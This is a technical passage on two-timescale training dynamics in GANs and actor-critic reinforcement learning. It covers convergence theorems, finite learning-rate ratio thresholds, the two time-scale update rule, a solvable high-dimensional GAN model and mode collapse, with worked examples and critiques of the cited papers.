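| 12 | $-2$ and $-3$ | converges without rotation | 0.67 |
| 20 | $-1.30$ and $-7.70$ | converges without rotation | 0.26 |
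| 100 | $-1.04$ and $-47.96$ | converges without rotation | 0.04 |

A very large ratio slows training. With $r = 12$ and a learning rate of 0.4 for $a$, every two steps reduce the distance from the solution by a factor of 25. At $r = 100$, the learning rate for $a$ must be about 0.04 to keep the fast weight from overshooting, and two steps then reduce the distance by only about 8%. The best-response calculation is therefore most accurate at a different ratio from the one that makes training fastest.

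### Reducing two learners to one

The same argument works for two networks with noisy gradients. Write $x$ for the slow weights and $y$ for the fast ones:

$$x_{n+1} = x_n + \alpha_n\big(F(x_n, y_n) + \text{noise}\big), \qquad y_{n+1} = y_n + \beta_n\big(G(x_n, y_n) + \text{noise}\big)$$

Over a stretch of training in which the fast learning rates $\beta_n$ add up to 1, the fast weights $y$ can move a substantial distance, but the slow weights $x$ move only about $\alpha_n/\beta_n$ times as far. If this ratio goes to zero, $x$ is practically constant, and $y$ follows $y' = G(x,y)$ to its best response $y^*(x)$.

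Now take a longer stretch, in which the slow learning rates $\alpha_n$ add up to 1. The fast weights get so many effective steps in this time that they settle again after each small move of $x$. We can therefore replace $y$ by $y^*(x)$, which leaves an equation for the slow weights alone:

$$x' = F\big(x, y^*(x)\big)$$

Bhatnagar, Borkar and Guin (2022), in *Actor-Critic or Critic-Actor?*, call the slow part quasi-static and the fast part quasi-equilibrated.

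In 1997 Borkar proved that the noisy updates converge, with probability 1, to the solution of the reduced equation. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, restate his conditions:

- $F$ and $G$ are Lipschitz, which means that a change in the weights changes the updates by at most a fixed multiple of that change.
- Each sequence of learning rates has an infinite sum, so the weights can travel as far as they need to. The squares have a finite sum, so the noise averages out.
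- The fraction $\alpha_n/\beta_n$ goes to zero.
- The noise has mean zero and bounded variance. (Borkar's own condition is slightly more general.)
- For every fixed $x$, the fast weights have a single best response that attracts them from any starting point, and this response is a Lipschitz function of $x$.
- The reduced equation also has a single point that attracts $x$ from everywhere.
- The weights stay bounded.

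The first condition excludes many real networks. Heusel and colleagues note that it fails for ReLU units, which have a kink at zero because they output zero for negative inputs.

The ratio $\beta_n/\alpha_n$ has to grow without limit, but it may do so very slowly. Bhatnagar and colleagues mention $\alpha_n = 1/(n+1)$ and $\beta_n = \log(n+2)/(n+2)$ as a permitted choice. With these rates, the ratio passes 2 within ten updates but needs about 160,000 updates to reach 12.

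Konda and Tsitsiklis adapted the argument to actor-critic methods, in which the data come from an environment whose next state depends on the current one. Their version requires $\sum_n (\alpha_n/\beta_n)^d$ to be finite for some positive $d$, which excludes the logarithmic example. It allows the rates $\alpha_n = 1/n$ and $\beta_n = n^{-0.6}$, for which the critic's rate is about 250 times the actor's after a million updates. If the critic's updates are linear in its weights and meet some regularity conditions, the critic's distance from its best response goes to zero regardless of what determines the actor's updates, as long as those updates don't get too large. We can therefore predict the critic from the actor's current policy without knowing how the actor learns.

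At a finite ratio, the fast part lags behind. In the game above with $r = 100$, $b$ settles at about $-2.04a$ instead of $-2a$, because it is still responding to the slightly larger $a$ from a moment earlier. This lag is why the slow eigenvalue in the table is $-1.04$ instead of $-1$.

### When there is no single, smooth best response

Suppose the fast weight follows $y' = r(y - y^3)$ and the slow one follows $x' = y - x$. The fast weight settles at 1 if it starts above zero and at $-1$ if it starts below, and $x$ follows it there. To predict where the pair ends up, we need to know where $y$ started as well as both rules. Heusel and colleagues cite a later theorem by Karmakar and Bhatnagar that permits several best responses, provided the fast weights eventually stay within the region that a single best response attracts.

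A best response can also disappear while the slow weight is moving. Take the $xy$ game from the previous section and give the fast learner an additional loss of $y^4/4 - y^2/2$, which has two minima:

$$x' = -y, \qquad y' = r\,(x + y - y^3)$$

While $y$ is near its upper response, $x$ falls. At $x \approx -0.385$ the upper response vanishes and $y$ drops from 0.58 to $-1.15$. Then $x$ rises to 0.385, where the lower response vanishes and $y$ jumps back up. For large $r$ the cycle takes about 1.6 units of the slow learner's time. Both rates are zero only at the origin, which is unstable at every ratio, so speeding up the fast learner makes the jumps sharper but doesn't end the cycle.

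In other games, such as the Dirac-GAN, the fast learner has no best response, so the reduction has nothing to substitute for $y$. Fiez and Ratliff computed the eigenvalues, which are $\pm i\sqrt{r}/2$ for the usual loss. A larger ratio $r$ makes the pair circle faster but never makes it converge. Adding the gradient penalty gives the discriminator a best response and makes the pair stable at every ratio. The speed of convergence still depends on both the ratio and the penalty weight. With a penalty weight of 0.3, the slowest part of the error decays at rate 0.15 for $r = 1$, 1.2 for $r = 8$ and 1.07 for $r = 16$. In their simulation, the pair also converged faster at $r = 8$ than at $r = 16$, although with some rotation. With a penalty weight of 1, every increase in the ratio above 1 slowed convergence.

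Even when the fast learner has a best response, that response can be useless to the slow learner. Heusel and colleagues describe a generator that has collapsed onto a few kinds of image. The best discriminator then outputs 1 where only real images lie and 0 where only generated ones lie. Because its output is constant within each region, the generator's gradient is zero and neither network can improve. Heusel and colleagues suggest avoiding such flat discriminators with weight decay, a penalty that pulls weights towards zero.

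### A finite threshold

The point $a = b = 0$ in the first game is a strict local minmax equilibrium. The fast learner is at a strict local maximum of $f$, and the slow learner is at a strict local minimum of $f(x, y^*(x))$, the value it gets once the fast learner has responded. In terms of second derivatives, with all gradients zero,

$$f_{yy} < 0, \qquad f_{xx} - f_{xy}\, f_{yy}^{-1} f_{yx} > 0$$

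where the inequalities refer to eigenvalues if $x$ and $y$ are lists of weights. In the example, $f_{yy} = -\tfrac{1}{2}$ and the second expression is $-1 + 2 = 1$. A strict local Nash equilibrium would instead need $f_{xx} > 0$, and here $f_{xx} = -1$.

According to Fiez and Ratliff, Jin and colleagues showed in 2020 that the stable points of gradient training coincide with the strict local minmax equilibria as the ratio goes to infinity, and control theorists already knew an equivalent result for general systems with two speeds. An infinite ratio is impossible in practice, so Fiez and Ratliff proved a finite version. A point is a strict local minmax equilibrium if and only if there is a finite ratio $r^*$ such that the point is stable at every ratio above $r^*$. The theorem assumes that the two matrices in the definition are invertible.

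A second theorem covers bad solutions that are stable at equal learning rates. For each of them, a finite ratio exists above which it is unstable. A pair of weights from another of their examples shows how this happens:

$$a' = -\tfrac{1}{2}(a + b), \qquad b' = r\left(\tfrac{a}{2} + \tfrac{b}{4}\right)$$

The second learner is trained to maximize its function, but at the origin it sits at a minimum and would leave immediately if $a$ were frozen. At equal speeds, $a$ reacts quickly enough to pull the second learner back. When the speed ratio $r$ is above 2, $a$ reacts too slowly and the pair leaves the origin. Strict local Nash equilibria, in contrast, are stable at every ratio.

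The ratio of learning rates can also change which solution training reaches. Fiez and Ratliff started runs at $(-10, -2)$ in a two-weight game with one Nash equilibrium and two other minmax equilibria. With equal learning rates, the weights converged to the Nash equilibrium at $(10.57, -8.95)$. At higher ratios, they converged to a much closer minmax equilibrium at $(-11.03, -11.03)$. So even someone who knew all the losses and the starting weights could predict the wrong end point if they had the wrong learning rates.

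The theorems are local, so they don't rule out training that cycles away from any solution. The formula for the threshold $r^*$ is exact, but it uses all the second derivatives at the solution, including those that couple the two networks. An engineer therefore can't compute $r^*$ from separate tests of the components, or before finding the solution. The argument also requires the losses to be exact opposites. Then $f$ is flat in $y$ at the best response, so the slow learner's ordinary gradient is also the gradient of $f(x, y^*(x))$. With two unrelated losses, these gradients differ, and the slow learner can settle at a point that isn't its best option given how the other learner responds.

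Fiez and Ratliff then trained GANs on small photographs (CIFAR-10) and faces (CelebA). They fixed the generator's initial learning rate at 0.0001, gave the discriminator 1, 2, 4 or 8 times that rate, and tried gradient penalties of weight 1 and 10, with three runs for each combination. They report that a higher ratio can considerably improve both stability and FID, the image-quality score from the previous section, and that the best ratio depends on the penalty, as in the Dirac-GAN. Because they raised the ratio only by increasing the discriminator's rate, the experiment can't fully separate the effect of the ratio from that of a faster discriminator.

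### The two time-scale update rule

Heusel and colleagues had applied the two-timescale theory to GANs three years earlier. Their two time-scale update rule gives the discriminator and the generator separate learning rates. They argued that the discriminator should learn new patterns before passing them on to the generator, because a generator that changes too fast keeps pushing the discriminator into new regions before the generator can use what the discriminator has learned. They adapted Borkar's theorem by replacing global attractors with local ones, and claimed that such training converges to a local Nash equilibrium. The proof covers any pair of GAN losses, including pairs that are not exact opposites.

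They tested the rule on DCGAN, an early convolutional GAN, and on WGAN-GP, and introduced FID to measure the results. The table shows the best FID for each method (lower is better).

| System and data | Separate rates | Single rate | Discriminator's rate divided by generator's, with separate rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCGAN, faces (CelebA) | 12.5 | 21.4 | 0.02 |
| DCGAN, CIFAR-10 | 36.9 | 37.7 | 0.2 |
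| DCGAN, bedrooms (LSUN) | 57.5 | 70.4 | 0.1 |
| WGAN-GP, CIFAR-10 | 24.8 | 29.3 | 3 |
| WGAN-GP, bedrooms (LSUN) | 9.5 | 20.5 | 3 |

On faces and bedrooms, all DCGAN runs with a single learning rate eventually diverged. The published DCGAN scores for the house-number dataset are identical to those for faces, which looks like a copying error.

Every score improved, but the last column fits the theory badly. In all the DCGAN runs the generator had the higher learning rate, on faces by a factor of 50. Heusel and colleagues reply that how strongly one network disturbs the other also depends on the losses, the architectures and the size of the gradients. That is true, but the theorem requires the generator's learning rate to become negligible compared with the discriminator's, and in these runs it was higher. In the WGAN-GP comparison, the single-rate version updated the discriminator five times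 for every generator update, while the new version updated it once at three times the generator's learning rate, so the baseline arguably had the greater separation of speeds. The scores are therefore good evidence for tuning the two learning rates separately, but weak evidence that a faster discriminator is what helps.

Their toy example has a similar difficulty, because its unequal learning rates gave the two learners the same speed. One learner lowers $(1 + x^2)(100 - y^2)$ by changing $x$, and the other raises it by changing $y$. Learning rates of 0.0001 for $x$ and 0.01 for $y$ worked best. But the function curves 100 times as strongly in $x$ as in $y$ near the solution, so with these rates $x$ and $y$ both shrink by 2% per step.

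Fiez and Ratliff point out that the theorem covers only shrinking learning rates, whereas Heusel and colleagues used constant ones in their experiments. Heusel and colleagues also used Adam, and to cover it in the proof they assumed that the average squared gradient stays constant during training. This assumption is more plausible for noisy gradients than for exact ones, which vanish near a solution.

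The claim about a Nash equilibrium is the weakest part. The proof shows only that the generator settles while the discriminator keeps responding to it, which is not enough to establish a Nash equilibrium. In the game with $a$ and $b$, the best response is unique and the reduced equation is stable, so two-timescale training converges to the origin. But the origin is not a local Nash equilibrium, because with $b$ held at 0, the slow learner could lower its loss by moving $a$ in either direction.

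Fiez and Ratliff reached a similar conclusion for GANs with a gradient penalty. Under nearly the same assumptions as Mescheder's convergence theorem, the second derivatives of the generator's loss with respect to its own parameters are all zero at the solution. The solution is therefore always a strict local minmax equilibrium and never a strict local Nash equilibrium, though it may be a Nash equilibrium in the weaker sense that neither network gains by changing alone. This fits Berard and colleagues' finding that trained generators end up at saddle points.

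### Swapping the speeds of actor and critic

In the usual actor-critic method, the critic learns faster than the actor. The method then approximates policy iteration, a standard way to compute the best policy when the rules of the environment are known. Policy iteration computes the value of every state under the current policy, changes the policy to choose the best action in each state according to those values, and repeats. A fast critic nearly finishes estimating the values before the actor has changed the policy much.

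Bhatnagar and colleagues asked what happens if the actor is the fast part instead, and named the result critic-actor. For nearly constant values, the actor has time to find the best action in every state. Bhatnagar and colleagues work with costs instead of rewards, so the best action is the one with the lowest sum of immediate cost and discounted future cost. The slow critic therefore moves towards

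$$\min_u \sum_j p(i,u,j)\big(g(i,u,j) + \gamma V(j)\big)$$

where $p(i,u,j)$ is the probability that action $u$ leads from state $i$ to state $j$, $g$ is the cost of that step and $V$ is the critic's current estimate. Repeatedly replacing the value of each state by this minimum is value iteration, the other standard method for computing a best policy.

In a simple example with one state, two actions cost 1 and 2 per step, and the discount factor is 0.9. The total discounted cost is 20 if the higher-cost action is always chosen and 10 if the lower-cost one is. The actor starts with the higher-cost action and the critic with its correct value, 20. Policy iteration switches to the lower-cost action and then computes its value, 10. Value iteration also switches immediately, but its value estimate goes from 20 to 19, 18.1 and 17.29, gradually approaching 10.

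Both orders arrive at the same policy and value, but during training a fast critic's estimate is close to what the current actor achieves, while a slow critic's can be far off. In the example, the slow critic may still estimate a cost of 19 when the actor already achieves 10. An engineer who wants to judge an agent's current performance from its critic therefore has to know whether the actor or the critic learns faster.

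Bhatnagar and colleagues proved that critic-actor converges to within any chosen distance of the optimal values when it stores a separate value for every state. The proof requires a limit on the size of the actor's weights that is large enough for the chosen accuracy, and training that keeps updating every state and action often enough. In their experiments, critic-actor was about as accurate as actor-critic and needed about as much computation.

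Swapping the speeds does not always work. In the game with $a$ and $b$, $a$ has no stable best response, so making it the fast learner would cause divergence. The swap works for actor and critic because each converges when the other is held fixed at any setting, and both reduced equations lead to the same solution. The usual order also had a theoretical advantage because the critic's problem is linear for a fixed policy, which allows convergence proofs for critics that are linear in their weights. In the swapped version, the minimum makes the problem nonlinear. Bhatnagar and colleagues note that the advantage no longer matters when the critic is a neural network.

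### Guarantees without a growing ratio

Heusel and colleagues wrote that with equal timescales one can prove only that the weights keep returning to some neighbourhood of the solution, and that this neighbourhood may be very large. For actor-critic methods, they cite a 2010 theorem by Di Castro and Meir, in which the actor and the critic share one shrinking sequence of learning rates and constants multiply the critic's updates. The theorem shows that training enters a neighbourhood of a local optimum infinitely often, though it may leave between visits. Larger constants shrink this neighbourhood, but not to zero, because the critic can't represent the true values exactly.

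This is too pessimistic as a general statement about equal timescales. Heusel and colleagues cite a 2007 result by Zhang and others that proves convergence for certain problems with unbiased gradients. Fiez and Ratliff later showed that a fixed ratio above $r^*$ is enough for local convergence with noisy gradients, if both learning rates shrink on the same suitable schedule. For a strict Nash equilibrium, any ratio works, including 1. They also argue against letting the ratio grow without limit, because the fast learner then settles too quickly, which in a GAN can leave the generator with almost no gradient.

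Borkar's theorem covers convergence from any starting point, but it assumes that best responses are well-behaved everywhere and that the ratio between the learning rates grows without bound. The finite-ratio theorem allows realistic learning rates, but it holds only near a solution, and the threshold for the ratio depends on that solution.

Separate timescales also leave different amounts of noise in the two parts. Each part's remaining error is proportional to the square root of its own learning rate, according to a result by Mokkadem and Pelletier that Heusel and colleagues restate. With $\alpha_n = 1/n$ and $\beta_n = n^{-0.6}$, the slow part's error after a million updates is about 0.001 and the fast part's is about 0.016, each multiplied by a constant that depends on the problem. A fast critic follows the actor closely on average but stays noisier.

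### Target networks and replay buffers

Many reinforcement learning systems have more than two speeds. A target network, for example, is a third part with its own timescale. It is a delayed copy of the critic that moves a small fraction of the way towards the current critic at each update. The critic computes its forecasting targets from this copy, so they don't shift with every change in its own weights.

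The delay can be large. Consider a single state with a reward of 1 per step and a discount factor of 0.9, so that the true value is 10. Let $v$ be the critic's estimate and $u$ the copy's, and let the copy move at 1% of the critic's speed:

$$v' = 1 + 0.9u - v, \qquad u' = 0.01\,(v - u)$$

For a fixed copy value $u$, the critic quickly settles at $1 + 0.9u$. The copy then follows $u' = 0.01(1 - 0.1u)$ and approaches 10 at a rate of 0.001. Without the copy, the critic would approach 10 at a rate of 0.1. An actor that learns at a rate of 0.02 is therefore five times slower than the critic without a copy, but about twenty times faster than the critic with one. Adding a target network can thus make an actor-critic system behave more like a critic-actor system, even though the learning rates of the actor and critic are unchanged.

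A replay buffer stores past experience, from which the training program draws random samples. The buffer's size sets the timescale. If it holds a million steps and each new step replaces the oldest, the average sample is half a million steps old and comes from an earlier version of the actor. Old samples do little harm to a critic that stores a separate value for every state and action, because the environment's response to an action doesn't depend on which policy chose it. The age of the samples affects only how often each entry is updated. A neural network critic can't fit every state equally well, and it fits those that appear often in the buffer better than the others. Its best response therefore depends on where earlier actors went as well as on what the current one does. An actor that changes substantially in the time it takes to replace the buffer's contents is not quasi-static for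 the critic, however small the actor's learning rate is.

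## A GAN model whose whole training course can be calculated

The convergence results so far hold only near a solution or require one learner to be much faster than the other. Wang, Hu and Lu (2018), in *A Solvable High-Dimensional Model of GAN*, analysed a GAN so simple that a few equations give its whole training run, even when the two learning rates are similar. The equations also show what we need to know about the two networks to predict the run, some of which we can't learn by testing each network separately.

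### The data and the two networks

Each real data point is a list of $n$ numbers:

$$y = Uc + \sqrt{\eta}\,a$$

The matrix $U$ contains $d$ hidden directions, or features, which have length 1 and lie at right angles to each other. The random numbers $c$ determine how far a data point extends along each feature, and the variance of each number, given by $\Lambda$, is the strength of its feature. The rest of the data point is Gaussian noise $a$ with noise level $\eta$. In the main experiment, $n$ is 5,000 and the two features have strengths 5 and 3. At a noise level of 2, the average squared length of the noise is 10,000, while that of the signal is 8.

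The generator makes samples in the same way, $\tilde y = V\tilde c + \sqrt{\eta}\,\tilde a$, and training changes only $V$. A perfect generator has $V = U$. The generator's noise level and feature strengths can differ from those of the data, but the formulas below assume they match.

The discriminator consists of a single direction $w$ of length 1. It scores a sample by its energy along this direction, $(w \cdot y)^2$, and the two networks train on the difference between real and generated energy:

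$$\min_V \max_w \; \mathbb{E}\big[(w \cdot y)^2\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[(w \cdot \tilde y)^2\big]$$

The discriminator therefore turns $w$ towards directions in which real data vary more than generated data. The generator reduces this difference by turning its own directions towards $w$. Each update uses one new real sample and two new generated ones. The learning rates are $\tau_D/n$ for the discriminator and $\tau_G/n$ for the generator, so $n$ updates count as one unit of time.

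### Three overlaps

With one feature, there are three directions to follow: the true direction $u$, the generator's $v$ and the discriminator's $w$. Wang and colleagues track the cosines of the angles between them:

$$p = u \cdot v, \qquad q = u \cdot w, \qquad s = v \cdot w$$

The overlap $p$ measures how well the generator has found the feature, and $q$ measures the same for the discriminator. The third overlap, $s$, measures how closely the two networks align with each other. It depends on both networks together, so comparing each one with the data can't reveal it.

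The generator's progress depends on all three:

$$p' = \tau_G \Lambda\, s\,(q - sp)$$

Suppose $p$ and $q$ are both 0.6. Geometrically, $s$ can then take any value from $-0.28$ to 1. The generator's overlap with the truth rises at $s = 0.5$, falls at $s = -0.28$, and doesn't change at $s = 1$. The overlap can therefore rise in one GAN and fall in another even when their components have identical scores.

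The other two overlaps follow

$$q' = \tau_D\big[(\Lambda + h)\,q - \Lambda ps\big]$$

$$s' = \tau_D\big[\Lambda pq - (\Lambda - h)\,s\big] + \tau_G \Lambda s(1 - s^2)$$

$$h = \big(1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\tau_D\eta\big)\Lambda s^2 - \big(1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\tau_D\eta\big)\Lambda q^2 - \tau_D\eta^2$$

The term $h$ keeps $w$ at length 1. Its last part, $-\tau_D\eta^2$, comes from the noise. Each noisy sample pushes $w$ slightly in an irrelevant direction, and shortening $w$ back to length 1 then reduces its overlap with the feature. With two features and $n = 5{,}000$, the networks have 15,000 weights, but nine overlaps are enough to calculate the course of training.

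### The limit theorem

The equations are exact only for infinitely many dimensions. Wang and colleagues proved that over a run of $nT$ updates in $n$ dimensions, the expected gap between the actual overlaps and the solution is at most $C(T)/\sqrt{n}$, where $C(T)$ doesn't depend on $n$. Quadrupling the dimension halves this bound. A single update changes the overlaps by roughly $1/n$, so the randomness largely averages out over many updates. The individual weights stay random, so two runs with the same settings can end with different weights but nearly the same overlaps.

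In analyses such as that of the Dirac-GAN, the learning rate goes to zero while the number of weights stays fixed, so the sampling noise disappears from the equations. In this model, the noise remains as the term $\tau_D\eta^2$.

The theorem has some gaps. In the proof, $C(T)$ grows exponentially with the length of the run. Wang and colleagues argue that strong regularisation keeps it bounded by preventing the overlaps from exceeding 1. This argument seems insufficient, since small timing errors can still add up in a run that oscillates. The theorem also assumes bounded derivatives, but the slope of the energy score isn't bounded. That probably matters little once $w$ has length 1, and the simulations match the equations well.

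Another difficulty is that the overlaps of random starting weights shrink towards zero as $n$ grows, and if all three overlaps are exactly zero, the equations predict that they never change. In real runs they do grow, because chance makes them start slightly away from zero. At $n = 5{,}000$ the initial overlaps are around 0.014, and a discriminator that learns a feature of strength 5 at noise level 2 with $\tau_D = 0.2$ needs about 25,000 samples to enlarge one to a substantial size. The exact number varies between runs, and predicting it requires measuring the initial overlaps.

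### How noise and learning rates select the outcome

Linearising the equations around $q = s = 0$ gives two conditions. The discriminator can start to learn a feature only if the signal is stronger than the shrinking effect of the noise. A perfect generator is stable only if the same effect is strong enough to damp the rotation between the two networks. For $\tau_G < 2\tau_D$, both conditions hold if

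$$\tau_D\eta^2 < \Lambda < \frac{2\tau_D^2\eta^2}{\tau_G}$$

Wang and colleagues tested three noise levels with $\tau_D = 0.2$ and $\tau_G = 0.04$. The formula gives the ranges below for those levels and, in the last row, for one they didn't test.

| Noise level $\eta$ | Learnable strengths | Outcome for strengths 5 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 to 2 | both too strong: the overlaps oscillate |
| 2 | 0.8 to 8 | the generator recovers both features |
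| 4 | 3.2 to 32 | the generator recovers only the stronger feature |
| 6 | 7.2 to 72 | both too weak: the generator learns nothing |

The third row is a simple form of mode collapse, in which a generator reproduces only part of the variety in the data. The first row is more surprising, because cleaner data make training fail. At perfect recovery, the eigenvalues for the stronger feature are about $0.06 \pm 0.44i$ at noise level 1 and $-0.06 \pm 0.44i$ at noise level 2, so the extra noise stabilizes training, as the gradient penalty did in the Dirac-GAN.

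Neither network oscillates when the other is frozen. If we freeze the generator, the discriminator settles on the direction in which real and generated data differ most, or loses that direction if the difference is too weak. If we freeze the discriminator, $v$ turns until it lies along $w$ and then stops. This holds at every noise level in the table, but at noise level 1 the two networks keep cycling when trained together.

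Even successful training stops short of perfect recovery. Once the generator's overlap with a feature is high enough, the remaining difference is too weak for the discriminator to detect through the noise, so the generator gets no further signal. At noise level 2, Wang and colleagues' formula gives final overlaps of about 0.90 for the stronger feature and 0.88 for the weaker one. Smaller learning rates and a slower generator bring both overlaps closer to 1.

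When a feature is too weak to learn, whether the generator ends up with it depends on how the generator started. At noise level 4, a generator that already had the weaker feature would keep it, because the discriminator can't detect that feature and so doesn't push the generator to change.

Wang and colleagues also mapped the regimes for a single feature at noise level 1, fixing $\tau_D$ at 0.3 and raising $\tau_G$. Training recovered the feature at $\tau_G = 0.03$, then went into one kind of cycle at 0.2 and another at 0.4. At 0.47 it settled again, but the discriminator kept some overlap with the feature. Speeding up the generator can therefore end the oscillation as well as start it, so a slower generator is not always more stable.

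### The two-stage course

When the generator learns slowly, a successful run with one feature has two stages. In the first, $q$ rises quickly while $p$ hardly changes, as the discriminator finds the feature in the real data. In the second, the generator turns towards the discriminator's direction, $p$ rises, and $q$ falls back to zero because real and generated data no longer differ enough along the feature.

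The equations give the speed of both stages. With strength 5, noise level 2 and the learning rates from the table, $q$ at first grows by a factor of $e$ (about 2.7) every 1.2 units of time. If the generator were useless and its weights were frozen, $q$ would level off at 0.84. When the generator can learn, this resting point is unstable, and $p$ grows by a factor of $e$ every 13 units. The second stage is about eleven times slower than the first, although the learning rates differ only by a factor of five.

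With two features, the discriminator must use its single direction $w$ for both. In the experiment at noise level 2, the discriminator first found the stronger feature, and the generator copied it. The discriminator then lost this feature and found the weaker one, which the generator also copied. At the end, the discriminator had no overlap with either feature, so examining it alone would not reveal which features the generator had learned from it.

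### Discriminators with several features

Bond and Doğan (2024), in *Exploring the Precise Dynamics of Single-Layer GAN Models*, gave the discriminator as many directions as the generator. The discriminator measures a sample's energy along all of these directions together, so the generator can learn every feature at once. The equations have the same form as before, but matrices replace the single overlaps.

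Both versions started from overlaps between 0.1 and 0.0001, with noise level 2 and the same learning rates as before. The new discriminator led to faster learning and higher final overlaps each time, and its advantage was largest for the smallest starting values. Interaction between the features also let the weaker feature nearly catch up with the stronger one. This is evidence against the common advice to keep the discriminator much weaker than the generator, though only for this simple type of GAN.

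For the MNIST digits, no one knows the true features. Bond and Doğan therefore compared the generator with the leading principal components, the directions in which the data vary most. They used the Grassmann distance, the square root of the summed squared angles between two sets of directions. For 16 features, the distance was 2.46 after one pass through the data, against 3.17 for the single-feature version after five passes. These distances correspond to typical angles of 35 and 45 degrees, so even the better generator was far from the principal components. It also oscillated around its final level, as the equations predict for the chosen learning rates and noise level.

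The paper also compares the GAN with Oja's method, a standard way to estimate principal components from one sample at a time. On a dataset of faces, Oja's method was faster at first, but the GAN eventually came closer to the reference. Bond and Doğan also claim that the GAN finds more meaningful features, which they judged by looking at pictures of the features.

### Correlated data and a test of the stability limit

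In real data, features often vary together or differ in strength between classes. *Effective Covariance Dynamics in Solvable High-Dimensional GANs* (Bond and Doğan, 2026) showed that describing training on such data requires no additional overlaps. Because the discriminator measures only squared quantities, the data affect training only through the average of $cc^\top$ over all classes. The eigenvalues of this matrix replace the feature strengths in the stability condition.

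Correlation can make weak features learnable. Suppose the threshold $\tau_D\eta^2$ is 0.8 and two features each have a variance of 0.6, of which 0.4 comes from a shared factor. Each feature is too weak to be learned on its own, but the variance along the direction that combines them equally is 1.0, so training can learn this combination. If the correlation is too strong, the top eigenvalue rises above the upper limit and training becomes unstable.

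Bond and Doğan checked the equations against simulated training with $n = 1{,}500$. In two of their tests they averaged over ten random seeds, and the simulated overlaps followed the predicted curves closely. A third test examined the stability limit. The data came from two classes:

- The first class had probability 0.3 and feature strengths of 1 and 1.
- The second class had probability 0.7 and feature strengths of 1 and 15.

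The average strength of the second feature is $0.3 \cdot 1 + 0.7 \cdot 15 = 10.8$. With $\tau_D = 0.5$ and noise level 1, the upper limit in the stability condition gives

$$\tau_G < \frac{2 \cdot 0.5^2 \cdot 1^2}{10.8} \approx 0.046$$

Bond and Doğan varied $\tau_G$ from 0.01 to 0.1, and training changed from convergence to divergence near the predicted value. This is a demanding test because they calculated the limit from the data and the settings, without fitting it to any training run. The limit has to be calculated for the data as a whole. For the second class alone it would be 0.033, so a generator learning rate of 0.04 would be too high for that class but safe for the mixture.

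They then tested a qualitative prediction on MNIST, FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing) and grey versions of the CIFAR-10 photographs. According to the equations, the feature strengths built into the generator affect both which directions it finally learns and how fast it learns them. For each dataset, one generator took its strengths from the principal components of each class, and another had random strengths between 0.5 and 5. The first learned more slowly but ended closer to the reference directions, while the second levelled off early and farther away. The result agrees with the theory, though the comparison favours the first generator, because its strengths and the reference directions both come from principal components. The CIFAR-10 samples are blurred, but Bond and Doğan didn't intend to compete with practical image generators.

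### What makes the model solvable

The calculation works because the future values of a few overlaps can be predicted from their current values alone. This depends on the generator being linear and on the discriminator responding to a sample only through its projections on a few directions. Even a small change to the model can break this property. Wang and colleagues note that a different type of regularisation may require solving an equation for the distribution of all the weights instead.

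The energy score also makes the task much easier than the one practical GANs face. On average, this discriminator can't distinguish two datasets with the same average of $yy^\top$, even if one contains digits and the other shapeless noise. The generator only has to find the main directions of variation, which standard methods can find with a single objective and no adversary. The model also gives the generator the correct form of the data in advance. It uses each sample only once, so it can't describe a discriminator that memorises its training images, and it trains with plain gradient steps, so it can't describe the effects of Adam.

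In the reviews published by the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2019), a reviewer of the paper by Wang and colleagues asked at what point the analysis becomes intractable for nonlinear generators. Wang and colleagues suggest that the random inputs $\tilde c$ could come from a trainable nonlinear model if its number of parameters stays fixed as $n$ grows. They leave the case where this number grows with $n$ to future work. Training also changes the features inside each layer of a deep network, and the three papers give no short list of overlaps that would determine how such a network develops.

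Exact theory has gone further for a single network without an adversary. *A solvable model of learning generative diffusion* (Cui, Pehlevan and Lu, 2025) calculates the distribution of samples from a diffusion model with a two-layer network, and how that distribution depends on the number of training samples. For GANs, Durr, Mroueh and colleagues (2023) replaced the generator with a set of interacting particles that represent its outputs. Their model is approximate, but it lets them study mode collapse without assuming a linear generator.

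## Behaviours that appear only when networks are trained together

For the simple GANs of the previous section, a few equations predict when the generator will learn only part of the data. Nobody has such equations for deep networks in general, so researchers have mostly learned how these networks behave together by training them. They have seen generators lose most of their variety, large GANs break down after a hundred thousand successful updates, and image translators hide data in their output, although no network's loss described any of these behaviours.

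### How a generator loses variety

Many datasets fall into clusters, or modes, such as the ten digits in MNIST. In mode collapse, the generator produces only a few of them. *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* (Metz, Poole and colleagues, 2016) attributes this to generator updates that treat the discriminator as fixed. The generator's best response to a fixed discriminator is to output only the image that scores highest, so each update moves it a small step towards producing one image. The discriminator then learns to give that image a low score, the generator moves on to another, and the two networks may never converge.

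Metz and colleagues trained a small GAN on points from eight clusters arranged in a ring. The generator moved round the ring, never covering more than one cluster at a time.

Their remedy, unrolling, takes the discriminator's reaction into account. Before each generator update, the training program simulates $K$ updates of the discriminator, which change its weights from $\theta_D$ to $\theta_D^K$. It then computes the generator's gradient through the simulation:

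$$\frac{df_K}{d\theta_G} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial \theta_G} + \frac{\partial f}{\partial \theta_D^K}\,\frac{d\theta_D^K}{d\theta_G}$$

Ordinary training uses only the first term, even if the discriminator gets several real updates between generator updates. The second term measures how a change in the generator would alter the discriminator's later weights. If the generator concentrates on one image, the simulated discriminator gives that image a lower score, which raises the generator's loss. With ten simulated updates, the generator soon covered the whole ring.

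A harder test used images made of three stacked digits, which gives 1,000 possible combinations. The table shows how many of them the generator produced.

| Discriminator's size relative to generator | No unrolling | 1 step | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 31 | 65 | 236 | 327 |
| One half | 628 | 524 | 732 | 817 |

The counts vary a lot between runs, so the drop from 628 to 524 is probably noise. The first column matters most for prediction. Doubling the discriminator's size raised the count twentyfold, although both losses stayed the same.

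### Why the loss doesn't reveal the missing modes

Even an ideal discriminator's loss doesn't measure how varied the generator's output is. Suppose the real data are ten equally common digits. One generator reproduces five of them perfectly and never produces the others. Another reproduces all ten perfectly half the time and outputs obvious junk the other half. The best discriminator for the first generator outputs ⅓ on the five digits it makes and 1 on the rest, while the best discriminator for the second outputs ⅔ on all digits and 0 on junk. The GAN objective $V$ is $-0.95$ in both cases, because the Jensen–Shannon divergence penalises missing data and junk symmetrically.

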